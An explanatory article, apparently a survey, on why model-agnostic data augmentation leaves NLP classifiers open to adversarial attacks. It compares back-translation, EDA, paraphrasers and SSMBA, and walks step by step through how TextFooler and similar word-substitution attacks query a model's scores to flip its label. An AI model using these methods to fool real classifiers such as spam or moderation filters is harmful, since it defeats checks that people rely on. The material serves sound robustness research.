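# Why model-agnostic data augmentation leaves NLP models open to adversarial attacks

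## Text classifiers, data augmentation and adversarial attacks

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. One of its standard tasks is text classification, which assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters do this, as do programs that sort news by topic or label reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Labelling is slow and costs money, so people who train classifiers often use data augmentation, which creates new training examples from existing ones, for instance by rewording a review and keeping its label.

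A classifier that does well on ordinary text can fail badly on text altered to make it fail. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such alterations. Many attacks work by rewording, but training a classifier on plenty of reworded text protects it only partly, at best.

### How a classifier learns

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the invented film review "A warm, funny film with a perfect cast," whose correct label is positive. The classifier computes a confidence score for each label, say 0.97 for positive and 0.03 for negative, and outputs the label with the higher score. If an attacker changes the wording and the positive score falls from 0.97 to 0.70, the label stays the same, but the attacker learns that the change brought the review closer to being misclassified. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks that use these scores "score-based", as opposed to attacks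 in which the attacker sees only the final label.

Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, written θ, so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. For classification the usual loss on a text *x* with correct label *y* is the negative logarithm of the score for that label. On the review above it is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. Had the classifier given "positive" a score of only 0.10, the loss would be about 2.3. Training lowers the average over all *n* training examples:

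$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The training loss is an average over the texts in the training set, so wordings that rarely occur there hardly affect it. A classifier can therefore have a very low average loss and still have a high loss on an odd but readable sentence.

Data augmentation adds examples to the training set, and therefore terms to the training loss. For example, a procedure might rewrite a film review as "A warm, funny movie with a perfect cast" and add that to the training set, labelled positive. The traditional procedures are back-translation (into another language and back), rule-based edits such as swapping or deleting words, and paraphrasing. These are model-agnostic because they work from the text alone, without using any information from the model that will train on their output. Other methods do use such information. *Transplant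 Then Regenerate*, a 2025 comparison of augmentation methods, includes LLM2LLM, in which a large language model writes new examples based on the ones the classifier got wrong.

People mostly use data augmentation to raise accuracy when labelled text is scarce, rather than to make models resist attacks. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), who present a software library for attacking and training NLP models in *TextAttack*, found that augmentation helped most when the training set was very small. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) describes smaller gains for the larger pretrained networks now in common use, and these gains shrink as the dataset grows.

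### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example here is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong, even though the alteration should not change the correct label. In a real example from Morris and colleagues, a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence after an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless".

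"A warm, funny film with a spotless cast" is an adversarial example if a given classifier labels it negative, but another classifier may label it correctly. An altered text is therefore adversarial only relative to a particular trained model, called the target model, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is adversarial.

An attack also needs rules for how an input may be altered. The input's perturbation set contains every altered version that the rules allow. For example, if the rules allow "flawless" or "spotless" in place of "perfect", and "movie" in place of "film", there are three choices for one word and two for the other. This gives six wordings, including the original, so the perturbation set has five members. Real attacks allow many more replacements at many more positions. The attack searches the set for a version that the target model misclassifies.

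An image can be altered too faintly for the eye to see, but any change to a text is visible. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* therefore sorts attacks by the kind of similarity they rely on. Some make typo-like changes, so that the new text looks like the old. Others keep the meaning close, including word-substitution attacks, which replace words with near-synonyms.

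Ensuring that an attack preserves a text's meaning remains a problem. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites work in which a significant portion of altered texts no longer fit their original label or left human raters disagreeing about it. Some apparent successes are therefore not model errors, and measured success rates are probably somewhat too high.

### Measuring an attack

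The experiments repeatedly use three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A defender wants a low attack success rate and high accuracy under attack.

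TextAttack works through a case with 200 short film reviews and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The model classified 157 of them correctly, for a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack left the other 43 alone, since the model already had them wrong. Of the 157 it tried, it succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 reviews out of 200, or 14.5%, as the accuracy under attack. When the attack runs only on correctly classified texts, as here, the three figures obey a simple relation:

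accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Accuracy under attack can therefore improve even as the model becomes easier to attack. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, and their data include an example. They trained a mid-sized language model to detect gender bias in text, with and without earlier training on related data. The earlier training raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%, but it also raised the average attack success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy under attack still rose slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%, because the model started with more correct answers. The attack success rate is the better measure of whether augmentation makes a model harder to attack.

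All of these figures except clean accuracy depend on the attack as well as the model. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on one LSTM with a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Its accuracy fell to 59.0% under an attack that imitates typing errors and to 2.2% under TextFooler, a word-substitution attack. A "robustness" figure therefore means little without knowing which attack produced it and how strict that attack's rules were.

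The two papers that matter most for the argument about augmentation also report their results differently. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give attack success rates and relative changes. Liu and Sun (2023), in *End-to-end Adversarial Sample Generation for Data Augmentation*, give accuracy under attack and changes in percentage points. A fall in attack success from 40% to 30% is ten percentage points but a relative reduction of 25%, so the same effect can look different in the two formats. Liu and Sun also test only on texts that the unaugmented model had classified correctly, so that model's accuracy under attack is 100% minus the attack success rate.

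### Datasets and models

Most of the experiments use a handful of public datasets. The sizes below for IMDB, SNLI and Quora come from Liu and Sun, those for Yelp and MR come from Yoo and Qi, and the size for AG News comes from *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021). Other experiments sometimes use only part of a dataset.

| Dataset | What the classifier receives | Labels | Training examples |
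|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A long film review | Positive, negative | 25,000 |
| Yelp | A customer's review of a business | Positive, negative | 30,000 (a sample) |
| MR | A short film review from Rotten Tomatoes | Positive, negative | about 8,500 |
| SNLI | A premise and a hypothesis | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 550,152 |
| AG News | A short news item | Four topics | 120,000 |
| Quora | Two questions from the Quora website | Duplicate, not duplicate | 363,660 |

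An IMDB review averages about 270 words and an SNLI pair about 22, so an attack on IMDB has far more places to make a change. MR has an unusually small training set.

The target models are usually BERT or RoBERTa. BERT, released in 2018, is a neural network trained to fill in hidden words across a large body of general text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. RoBERTa, released in 2019, keeps BERT's basic design but was trained for longer on more text. Their standard versions have 110 million and 125 million parameters, far fewer than current large language models, but most of the direct evidence about augmentation and attacks comes from networks of about this size.

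### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Researchers in this field use "robustness" in two senses. Wang and colleagues define both as the accuracy of a model trained on examples from a distribution *D* when it is tested on examples from some other distribution *D′*. *D′* may arise naturally, when the model is applied to another dialect, other writers or a newly collected dataset, or somebody may construct it by altering the inputs to cause errors.

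A model can classify reviews from a new domain well and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Yoo and Qi trained BERT normally on IMDB film reviews and measured 94.0% accuracy on IMDB's test set and 92.1% on Yelp's business reviews, a drop of less than two points. Their word-substitution attack, A2T, succeeded on 42.9% of its attempts against the same kind of model on IMDB. A2T uses the model's own gradients to decide which words to change first, whereas Yelp's reviewers were not trying to fool a classifier.

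An augmentation method may improve only one kind of robustness. SSMBA, for example, corrupts a text and has BERT reconstruct it. Its inventors proposed it to improve robustness on out-of-domain text, and good results there would not show how well it protects a model against attacks. Wang and colleagues note that the link between the two kinds of robustness is underexplored in NLP. They report that in computer vision, robustness to synthetic alterations may bring little or no gain under natural shifts.

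### The claim and its origin

In their introduction, Liu and Sun list back-translation, rule-based modification and paraphrasing as the traditional augmentation methods, and describe them as model-agnostic and based on the distribution of the training data. They argue that models trained with the augmented data remain vulnerable because "the attacking techniques are designed for finding the weakness of the target model".

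In most of the attack literature, a targeted attack forces one chosen wrong label, such as changing an SNLI prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) writes the targeted aim as an inequality in which the altered text must give the chosen label a higher score than any other label. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that the distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because a positive review can only be misclassified as negative.

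In the argument about augmentation, "targeted" means aimed at one trained model, regardless of which wrong label results. "Model-specific" is the less confusing term, because "targeted" usually describes an attack that seeks a particular wrong label. TextFooler is untargeted in that usual sense, although it chooses its changes by querying a particular model. Nearly all the classification attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogue are also untargeted in that sense.

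The claim has a factual part (augmented models are still vulnerable) and an explanation (augmentation is based on the data, while attacks target the model). Liu and Sun's experiments test the factual part only narrowly, since SSMBA is the only conventional augmentation method they compare. They did not test back-translation, rule-based edits or ordinary paraphrasing. They use the claim to motivate their own method, A3, which trains a paraphrasing network to produce texts that a separate, already trained classifier gets wrong, then reuses those texts to train other models.

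A3 does not use information about the target model either, so even on Liu and Sun's own view, the lack of this information cannot fully explain the weakness of traditional augmentation. Much of the explanation must be that traditional augmentation does not search for any model's errors.

Liu and Sun cite Yoo and Qi for this claim. Yoo and Qi do describe attacks as a search guided by the target model, but they also trained models on data from SSMBA and back-translation. They call it "surprising" that this can lower attack success, although it can also do harm on a small dataset such as MR. Most attacks that had worked before still worked afterwards, so "still vulnerable" is a fair description, but the paper does not support reading it as "no less vulnerable".

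## How back-translation, rule-based edits and paraphrasing make new training text

Back-translation, rule-based edits and paraphrasing all take a labelled text, change it at random and return a copy with the same label. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) describes any such method as a probability distribution, q(x′ | x), over the possible copies x′ of a text x. The paper counts a method as valid only if every copy it can produce has the same correct label as the original.

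A classifier trained on the copies minimises their average loss:

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(x' \mid x_i)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x')\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 is an average over copies, weighted by how often the method produces them. In practice the training set also contains the originals. The classifier's parameters θ appear in the loss but not in q, which makes the method model-agnostic. It produces "a spotless cast" equally often whether or not the classifier mislabels the phrase. A wording with a probability of one in a million under q will almost certainly be missing from the training set.

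### Back-translation

Back-translation comes from machine translation. Translation systems learn from sentences paired with human translations, which are scarce, while text in a single language is plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used extra German text to train an English-to-German system. They machine-translated 3.6 million German sentences into English, then trained the system to produce the original German from the machine-made English. This raised the system's score on news texts by 2.8 to 3.4 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100.

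Translation errors did limited harm in Sennrich and colleagues' back-translation experiments, because the German side of each sentence pair was always genuine. When they improved the German-to-English step by 2.7 BLEU points, the final English-to-German system gained only about half a point.

Text classification needs a full round trip. The procedure translates an English review into another language, the pivot, and then translates the result back into English. The copy keeps the original's label. If *z* is the text in the pivot language, the distribution is

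$$q(x' \mid x) = \sum_{z} p_{\text{back}}(x' \mid z)\, p_{\text{out}}(z \mid x)$$

Both factors are translation models whose parameters are separate from θ. The classifier trains on the machine-translated text, so a translation error that reverses the opinion produces a wrongly labelled training example. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, point out that errors can arise in both directions and carry over from the first translation to the second, and that this problem is worst for languages with poor translation systems.

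Back-translation might turn the review "A warm, funny film with a perfect cast" into the French "Un film chaleureux et drôle, avec une distribution parfaite", then back into English as "A warm and funny film with a perfect cast". A weaker system might return "a perfect distribution", because "distribution" is the French word for a film's cast. That copy is odd but still positive. But if a review mentions "a hardly perfect cast" and the translation drops "hardly", the copy's label is wrong.

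Researchers have chosen different pivot languages and different rules for which copies to keep. Xie and colleagues used French. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, used German, produced six English candidates for each sentence and kept the one furthest from the original in word edits. Corbeil and Abdi Ghavidel (2021), in *Assessing the Eligibility of Backtranslated Samples Based on Semantic Similarity*, translated through ten pivot languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Yoruba, and discarded copies that a separate network scored as too far from the original in meaning. The strictest of their three thresholds worked best.

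Longpre and colleagues wanted varied text, whereas Corbeil and Abdi Ghavidel wanted new text whose labels stayed correct. This difference may be partly due to the task. Corbeil and Abdi Ghavidel trained models to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, so any change in meaning can make the label wrong, while a favourable film review can change a good deal and still be favourable.

The new text also depends on how the translation system picks its words. At each position, the system assigns a probability to every possible next word. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial translations, often five, and extends them until it has a complete sentence. Sampling instead draws each word at random according to its probability.

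*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) compares human and back-translated text by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Human text had a perplexity of 75, and beam-search output had 72, making it slightly more predictable than human text. Freely sampled output had a perplexity of 500, but restricting sampling to the ten most probable words at each step gave 87.

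Translation systems trained on the freely sampled text averaged 33.5 BLEU, compared with 31.8 for those trained on the beam-search text. But the sampled text also included content that was not in the source. The translation of a German sentence about fairness began with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the original, and *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a sampled translation with a second sentence unrelated to the source. In a film review, an invented sentence might express the opposite opinion.

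One compromise is nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of words that together hold a chosen share of the probability. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) includes this method. Another compromise is sampling with an adjustable "temperature", which makes improbable words more or less likely. Xie and colleagues did this because they found that variety among the paraphrases was important.

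### Easy Data Augmentation

Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) needs no neural network at all. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, use only a synonym dictionary, WordNet, and some random choices. For each copy, the program picks one of four operations:

- **Synonym replacement** picks *n* words at random, leaving out stop words (very common words such as "a" and "with"), and replaces each with a random synonym.
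- **Random insertion** takes a random synonym of a random word in the sentence, again leaving out stop words, and inserts it at a random position. It does this *n* times.
- **Random swap** exchanges two randomly chosen words, *n* times.
- **Random deletion** removes each word with probability *p*.

A parameter α sets the share of words to change. For a text of *l* words, *n* = α*l*, and the deletion probability *p* equals α. A second parameter, n_aug, sets how many edited copies to make of each original. Wei and Zou recommend α = 0.05 with 16 copies for a training set of 500 examples, and α = 0.1 with four copies for 5,000 examples or more.

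The example review has eight words, so α = 0.1 gives *n* = 0.8, in practice one word. An IMDB review of 270 words would have 27 words changed. Possible copies of the short review are:

| Operation | Possible copy |
|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | A warm, funny movie with a perfect cast |
| Random insertion | A warm, funny film with picture a perfect cast |
| Random swap | A perfect, funny film with a warm cast |
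| Random deletion | A warm film with a perfect cast |

The program replaces and inserts words without regard to context. In Wei and Zou's example, "the back roads of life" becomes "the backward road of life", and an insertion puts "funniness" in the middle of a sentence. Longpre and colleagues therefore added a part-of-speech check, so that the verb "back" in "to back the government" could not become "rear".

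Deletion is the edit that most obviously risks making the label wrong. At α = 0.1, it removes the "not" from "not a perfect film" in one in ten of the copies it produces. A quarter of all copies use deletion, so 2.5% of all copies lose the "not" but are still labelled negative.

To check whether altered sentences keep their labels, Wei and Zou trained a network on a dataset of pros and cons, then ran it on test sentences and nine altered copies of each. They plotted the network's internal representations in two dimensions and found that the copies lay close to their originals. This is fairly weak evidence that the labels still hold, because a network that fails to detect a missing "not" would also place the copy near its original.

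Copies with wrong labels can still be useful. According to Pluščec and Šnajder, random swaps and deletions do not reliably preserve labels, but they improve accuracy more than synonym replacement and insertion, which usually preserve them.

### Trained paraphrasers

A paraphrase generator is a neural network, usually trained on pairs of paraphrases, that rewrites a sentence while keeping roughly the same meaning. Beam search can produce several versions, but the top few tend to be near-copies of each other. Konno (2019), in reading-group slides, describes them as alike in syntax and different only in individual words.

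Kumar, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Optimization-based Diverse Paraphrasing and its Effectiveness in Data Augmentation*, choose the whole set of paraphrases together. Their procedure rewards a set for fidelity to the original sentence and for diversity among its members. The scoring function *F* is monotone, so adding a paraphrase never lowers the score, and submodular, so a paraphrase adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one it contains:

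$$F(A \cup \{s\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{s\}) - F(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } s \notin B$$

Suppose the set already contains "A warm, funny movie with a perfect cast". Adding "A warm, funny picture with a perfect cast" gains little, while adding "The actors are perfect, and the film is funny and warm" gains more because it introduces a new sentence structure. Kumar and colleagues tested the method as augmentation for recognising what a user of a dialogue system wants and for recognising paraphrases.

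Other generators let the user specify the sentence structure. SCPN, a system from 2018, learned to do this from about 50 million paraphrase pairs. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, built a similar system, SynPG, that trains on ordinary sentences instead of paraphrase pairs. SynPG learns to rebuild a sentence from its unordered words and its grammatical structure. To paraphrase a sentence, the user supplies its words with a different structure.

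The user normally specifies only a template, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and a second network generates the detailed structure. With that template, the example review could become "The warm, funny film has a perfect cast". A filter then removes outputs that share too few word sequences with the original or score too low on similarity of meaning.

Changing a sentence's structure can change its meaning. In Huang and Chang's examples, "can you adjust the cameras?" becomes the statement "you can adjust the cameras", and one template adds "perhaps" to an assertion about someone's childhood pictures. Adding "perhaps" would probably not change a sentiment label, but adding it to a premise in SNLI could change the correct label from "entailment" to "neutral".

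Huang and Chang asked human raters to judge filtered outputs. The raters said 23.7% of SynPG's sentences were not paraphrases at all, compared with 14.0% of back-translated ones. SynPG also produced more ungrammatical sentences, which Huang and Chang attributed to its larger structural changes.

### SSMBA

SSMBA hides some of the words in a text and has a language model fill the gaps. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) assume that natural sentences make up a small region among all possible strings of words. Hiding words moves a sentence out of that region, and filling the gaps brings it back in at a nearby point.

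The program first selects a set percentage of the text's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It blanks out 80% of the selected tokens, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% as they were. A network trained to predict hidden words, such as RoBERTa, then draws replacements from its full range of predictions. Ng and colleagues made five copies of each example. They use *q* for the damaging step alone, but in the notation here q(x′ | x) covers both steps. If *c* is the damaging step, *r* the repair and *m* the damaged text, then

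$$q(x' \mid x) = \sum_{m} r(x' \mid m)\, c(m \mid x)$$

One damaged version of the example review is "A ____, funny film with a ____ cast", which the repair network might fill in as "A charming, funny film with a talented cast". The network has no access to the label, so it could also produce "A dull, funny film with a weak cast", though the surrounding words make that less likely. Ng and colleagues therefore allow a classifier trained on the original data to label the new text, as an alternative to keeping the old label.

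That option uses a trained classifier only to choose the label *y′*, so the classifier doesn't affect the text *x′*. Ng and colleagues also chose the labelling method and the percentage of damaged tokens by checking accuracy on validation data. These choices bring in a little information about the trained models, but only through a few settings that apply to the whole dataset and don't identify which sentences a model gets wrong.

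SSMBA can damage much of a sentiment example and still produce useful training text. In one set of tests on Amazon reviews, accuracy on unfamiliar product categories peaked when 45% of tokens were damaged, and models trained on copies with 95% damaged still beat the unaugmented model. A classifier supplied the labels in those tests, which probably helps explain why text so far from the original remained useful. For natural language inference, the task SNLI covers, heavy damage lowered accuracy below that of the unaugmented model.

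### Large language models as paraphrasers

A general-purpose large language model (LLM) can paraphrase on request, without a pivot language, a template or a training set of paraphrase pairs. The distribution of new text then also depends on the instruction, so it becomes q(x′ | x, instruction). The instruction can specify the label to preserve or a more formal style. An LLM asked for a casual version of the example review might return "Such a sweet, hilarious movie, and everyone in it is spot on", which shares almost no content words with the original.

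Back-translation is now one of several rewrites that an LLM can be instructed to make. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool from IBM Research for rewording the inputs to language models. Its LLM-based rewrites include free paraphrase, changes of register and back-translation. Unlike the tool's rule-based edits, they can't be reproduced exactly, because the same request may return a different text. They also change more of the text. The median edit distance, scaled so that 0 means an identical text, was as high as 0.52 for LLM-based rewrites, against 0.13 for character-level edits such as changes to capitalization.

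LLMs now also do some of the checking. Tran used a second LLM to judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. Layout changes always passed. Only 74% of word-level edits passed, a group that includes typing errors, dropped stop words and synonyms, so simple edits like those EDA makes are more likely to change meaning than they appear. The judge can be wrong, though, as when it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

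Tran's tool is for testing models on reworded inputs, and the pass rates do not show whether the rewrites would be good training data. Augmentation with an LLM is also not always model-agnostic. In LLM2LLM, for example, q depends on θ through the classifier's errors.

### Which wordings each method produces

The probabilities are easiest to work out for EDA. The example review has five words that are not stop words: "warm", "funny", "film", "perfect" and "cast". A quarter of the copies use synonym replacement, and a fifth of those replace "perfect", so 5% of all copies replace it. If the dictionary listed ten synonyms for "perfect", each would replace it in 0.5% of copies.

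At this setting, EDA changes only one word in so short a text, so it cannot produce a copy with two replacements, such as "A warm, funny movie with a flawless cast". Random deletion with *p* = 0.1 produces an exact duplicate 43% of the time, because each of the eight words has a 90% chance of staying in place (0.9⁸).

Back-translation can change several words at once, but beam search favours the most probable wording, so a rare word may come back as a common one, but seldom the reverse. The sentence structure often stays close to the original. Huang and Chang checked how often a generated sentence had the same top-level structure as a reference paraphrase. On their main dataset, back-translated sentences matched in 29.0% of cases and unaltered originals in 33.6%. Their model, SynPG, matched in 71.0%, but it was given the reference's structure as input.

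These tendencies follow from the procedures:

| Method | Common in its output | Almost absent from its output |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation with beam search | Frequent words, standard phrasing, small changes of grammar | Rare synonyms, slang, spelling mistakes |
| Back-translation with free sampling | A wider vocabulary, sometimes invented content | One chosen rare word with everything else unchanged |
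| EDA | Dictionary synonyms, scrambled or missing words | Fluent sentences with a new structure |
| SynPG | The original's content words in the requested structure | Structures for which nobody wrote a template |
| SSMBA | Words that fit the context, including some with another meaning | A new order for the words that remain |
| LLM paraphrase | Fluent, idiomatic sentences | Misspellings and broken grammar, unless requested |

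### Effects on clean accuracy

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with two kinds of network, neither pretrained on general text. With 500 training examples, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9%. With the full datasets, the gain was only 0.8 points, from 87.8% to 88.6%. Models trained with EDA on half the data also reached 88.6%, slightly more than the best average without augmentation. Wei and Zou doubted that EDA would do much for pretrained models such as BERT.

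Back-translation can also help a classifier learn from unlabelled text. Xie and colleagues trained a model on only 20 labelled IMDB reviews and a large pool of unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled review, they trained the model to give the same prediction for the original and its back-translated copy. It reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the previous best model, which was trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

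The quality of the back-translations may not have been decisive. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) repeats the approach with random word replacement instead and gets equal or better results on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. On a dataset of scientific text, back-translation gave an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, 7.5 points below that of ordinary training. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the translation models were not trained on scientific writing.

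Longpre and colleagues then systematically tested the doubt about pretrained models. They trained three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six datasets, using from 500 examples up to the full training set of at most about 9,000. They tuned each model separately with EDA, with back-translation and without augmentation. The gains below are for the better of the two methods, in percentage points, averaged over the six datasets.

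| Model | Gain with 500 examples | Gain with the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.03 |

Even these figures slightly overstate the benefit of augmentation, because choosing between two methods gave it twice as many tuning runs as ordinary training. Much of BERT's gain also came from a single dataset, MNLI, which has the same kind of task as SNLI.

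Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides what augmentation is meant to add. They looked at film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but an LSTM classified correctly only with it. These reviews had unusual vocabulary and sentence structures. A hundred of them contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 in a hundred random reviews. The vast body of text used for pretraining already contains many such words.

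Experiments by Ng and colleagues in the same year gave more mixed results. SSMBA raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 85.7%, while back-translation made no difference and EDA lowered it to 83.4%. EDA did even worse with networks that had no pretraining. It reduced their accuracy on test texts from the training domain in all four sentiment datasets, by about 2.6 points on average. Wei and Zou had reported gains with the same kinds of network, but most of the training sets used by Ng and colleagues had around 25,000 examples or more, so there was less need for extra data.

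Corbeil and Abdi Ghavidel reported larger benefits for pretrained models. Most of the six networks they tested gained around 3% in F1 when training data was scarce, and one gained 7.6% with 750 examples. With nearly the full set of 3,668 examples, the gains were about 1% or less, and BERT's score fell slightly. Longpre and colleagues tuned every model, but Corbeil and Abdi Ghavidel used one standard training configuration throughout, which may have left their unaugmented models more room for improvement.

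More drastic rewording can lower accuracy. Huang and Chang added four SynPG paraphrases for each training example, mainly to make classifiers resist an attack that rearranges sentences. The classifiers became somewhat more resistant, but their accuracy on unaltered short film reviews fell from 91.9% to 88.9%, and on a paraphrase-recognition task from 84.1% to 80.1%.

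## How an attack finds the inputs on which one model fails

An attack makes much the same kinds of edits as the augmentation methods, but it runs the target model on the edited texts and uses the scores to choose the next edit. Morris and colleagues built their TextAttack library around the four parts of such an attack. The goal defines what counts as success, usually any wrong label. The permitted edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, produce altered texts. The constraints rule out altered texts that differ too much from the original, for example in meaning or grammar. The search method determines which edits to try and in what order.

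The permitted edits and the constraints together define the perturbation set, and neither depends on the target model. TextAttack's augmentation tools reuse both but leave out the goal and the search.

An attack has to search because the set of possible perturbations is too large to test in full. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered versions of a text with *W* words and *T* possible replacements for each. The review "A warm, funny film with a perfect cast" has about 345 million altered versions if the attack can replace only its five non-stop words and has 50 options for each.

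### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) presents TextFooler, which is designed for an attacker who can send a model queries, each a single text, and read its scores, but can't see its parameters.

TextFooler first finds out which words matter most to the model. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If *F_Y* is that score, *X* the text and *X*∖*w* the text without the word *w*, the word's importance is

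$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the score for the new label. For the example review, an invented classifier might give these invented scores:

| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | |
| perfect | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| warm | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| funny | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| cast | 0.95 | 0.02 |
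| film | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| A, with, a | 0.97 each | 0.00 |

Ranking the review's eight words takes nine queries, one for the full review and one for each word. TextFooler then drops the stop words from the ranking and starts with "perfect".

To find replacements for a word, TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. These vectors were adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler measures nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Jin and colleagues give the minimum similarity as 0.7, but later papers give it as 0.5.

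Suppose the list for "perfect" contains "flawless", "ideal", "spotless", "perfectly" and "perfection". A part-of-speech filter removes "perfectly" and "perfection" because they are not adjectives. TextFooler puts each remaining word into the review and compares the new sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards any replacement that lowers the similarity below a threshold. Suppose all three adjectives pass.

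TextFooler now queries the target model again with each substitute. The invented scores are 0.94 with "flawless", 0.91 with "ideal" and 0.70 with "spotless". The label is still positive in every case, so TextFooler keeps "spotless", which lowered the score most, and moves on to "warm".

Three replacements for "warm" pass the filters. With "spotless" already in place, the score is 0.62 for "cosy", 0.43 for "balmy" and 0.21 for "lukewarm". Both "balmy" and "lukewarm" make the label negative. When several replacements succeed, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original according to the encoder. If that is "balmy", the attack stops and returns "A balmy, funny film with a spotless cast". If no replacement for "warm" had worked, TextFooler would have continued with "funny", and the attack would have failed if it ran out of words to replace.

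| Step | Consults the target model? | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Score the original review | Yes | 1 |
| Delete each word and rank the words | Yes | 8 |
| Drop stop words | No | 0 |
| List near-synonyms | No | 0 |
| Filter by part of speech and sentence similarity | No | 0 |
| Score three replacements for "perfect" | Yes | 3 |
| Score three replacements for "warm" | Yes | 3 |
| Choose a replacement, or stop | Uses scores already obtained | 0 |

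The whole attack takes 15 queries. If each of the five content words had three usable replacements, testing every combination would take 1,023.

Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT needed an average of 166 queries per text for MR film reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 for IMDB reviews of about 215 words. It cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR by changing 16.7% of the words, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB by changing only 6.1%.

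Many of the resulting texts fool only the model that guided the search. An LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. On SNLI, the two other models that Jin and colleagues tested correctly classified only 58.2% and 54.6% of the altered examples, so different models share some weaknesses, to a degree that depends on the task.

### Other sources of replacement words

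PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") takes its replacements from WordNet, the same dictionary that EDA uses. Unlike TextFooler, it ranks each word by multiplying two changes in the model's score: the change when an "unknown word" symbol replaces the word, and the largest change that any of the word's synonyms can produce. PWWS therefore has to test the synonyms of every word before it makes its first change. Apart from using WordNet synonyms, its original version has no constraint on meaning.

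BERT-Attack and BAE use a masked language model such as BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides part of the text and has BERT fill the gap, and it can also insert new words. SSMBA fills gaps in much the same way for augmentation, but it draws its replacements at random, whereas BAE tests its candidates on the target model and keeps the most damaging.

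*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in place when BERT suggests replacements, rather than hiding it. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". Even with the word visible, BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary. When the target is also a BERT classifier, the attack involves two copies of BERT. One suggests words without information about the target's errors. The other is the target, whose scores determine which words to replace and which suggestions to keep.

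On IMDB, BERT-Attack used fewer queries than TextFooler (454 compared with 1,134) and left BERT with slightly lower accuracy (11.4% compared with 13.6%). The attacks also used different candidate words and constraints, so these figures don't show which has the better search.

### Search methods and their cost

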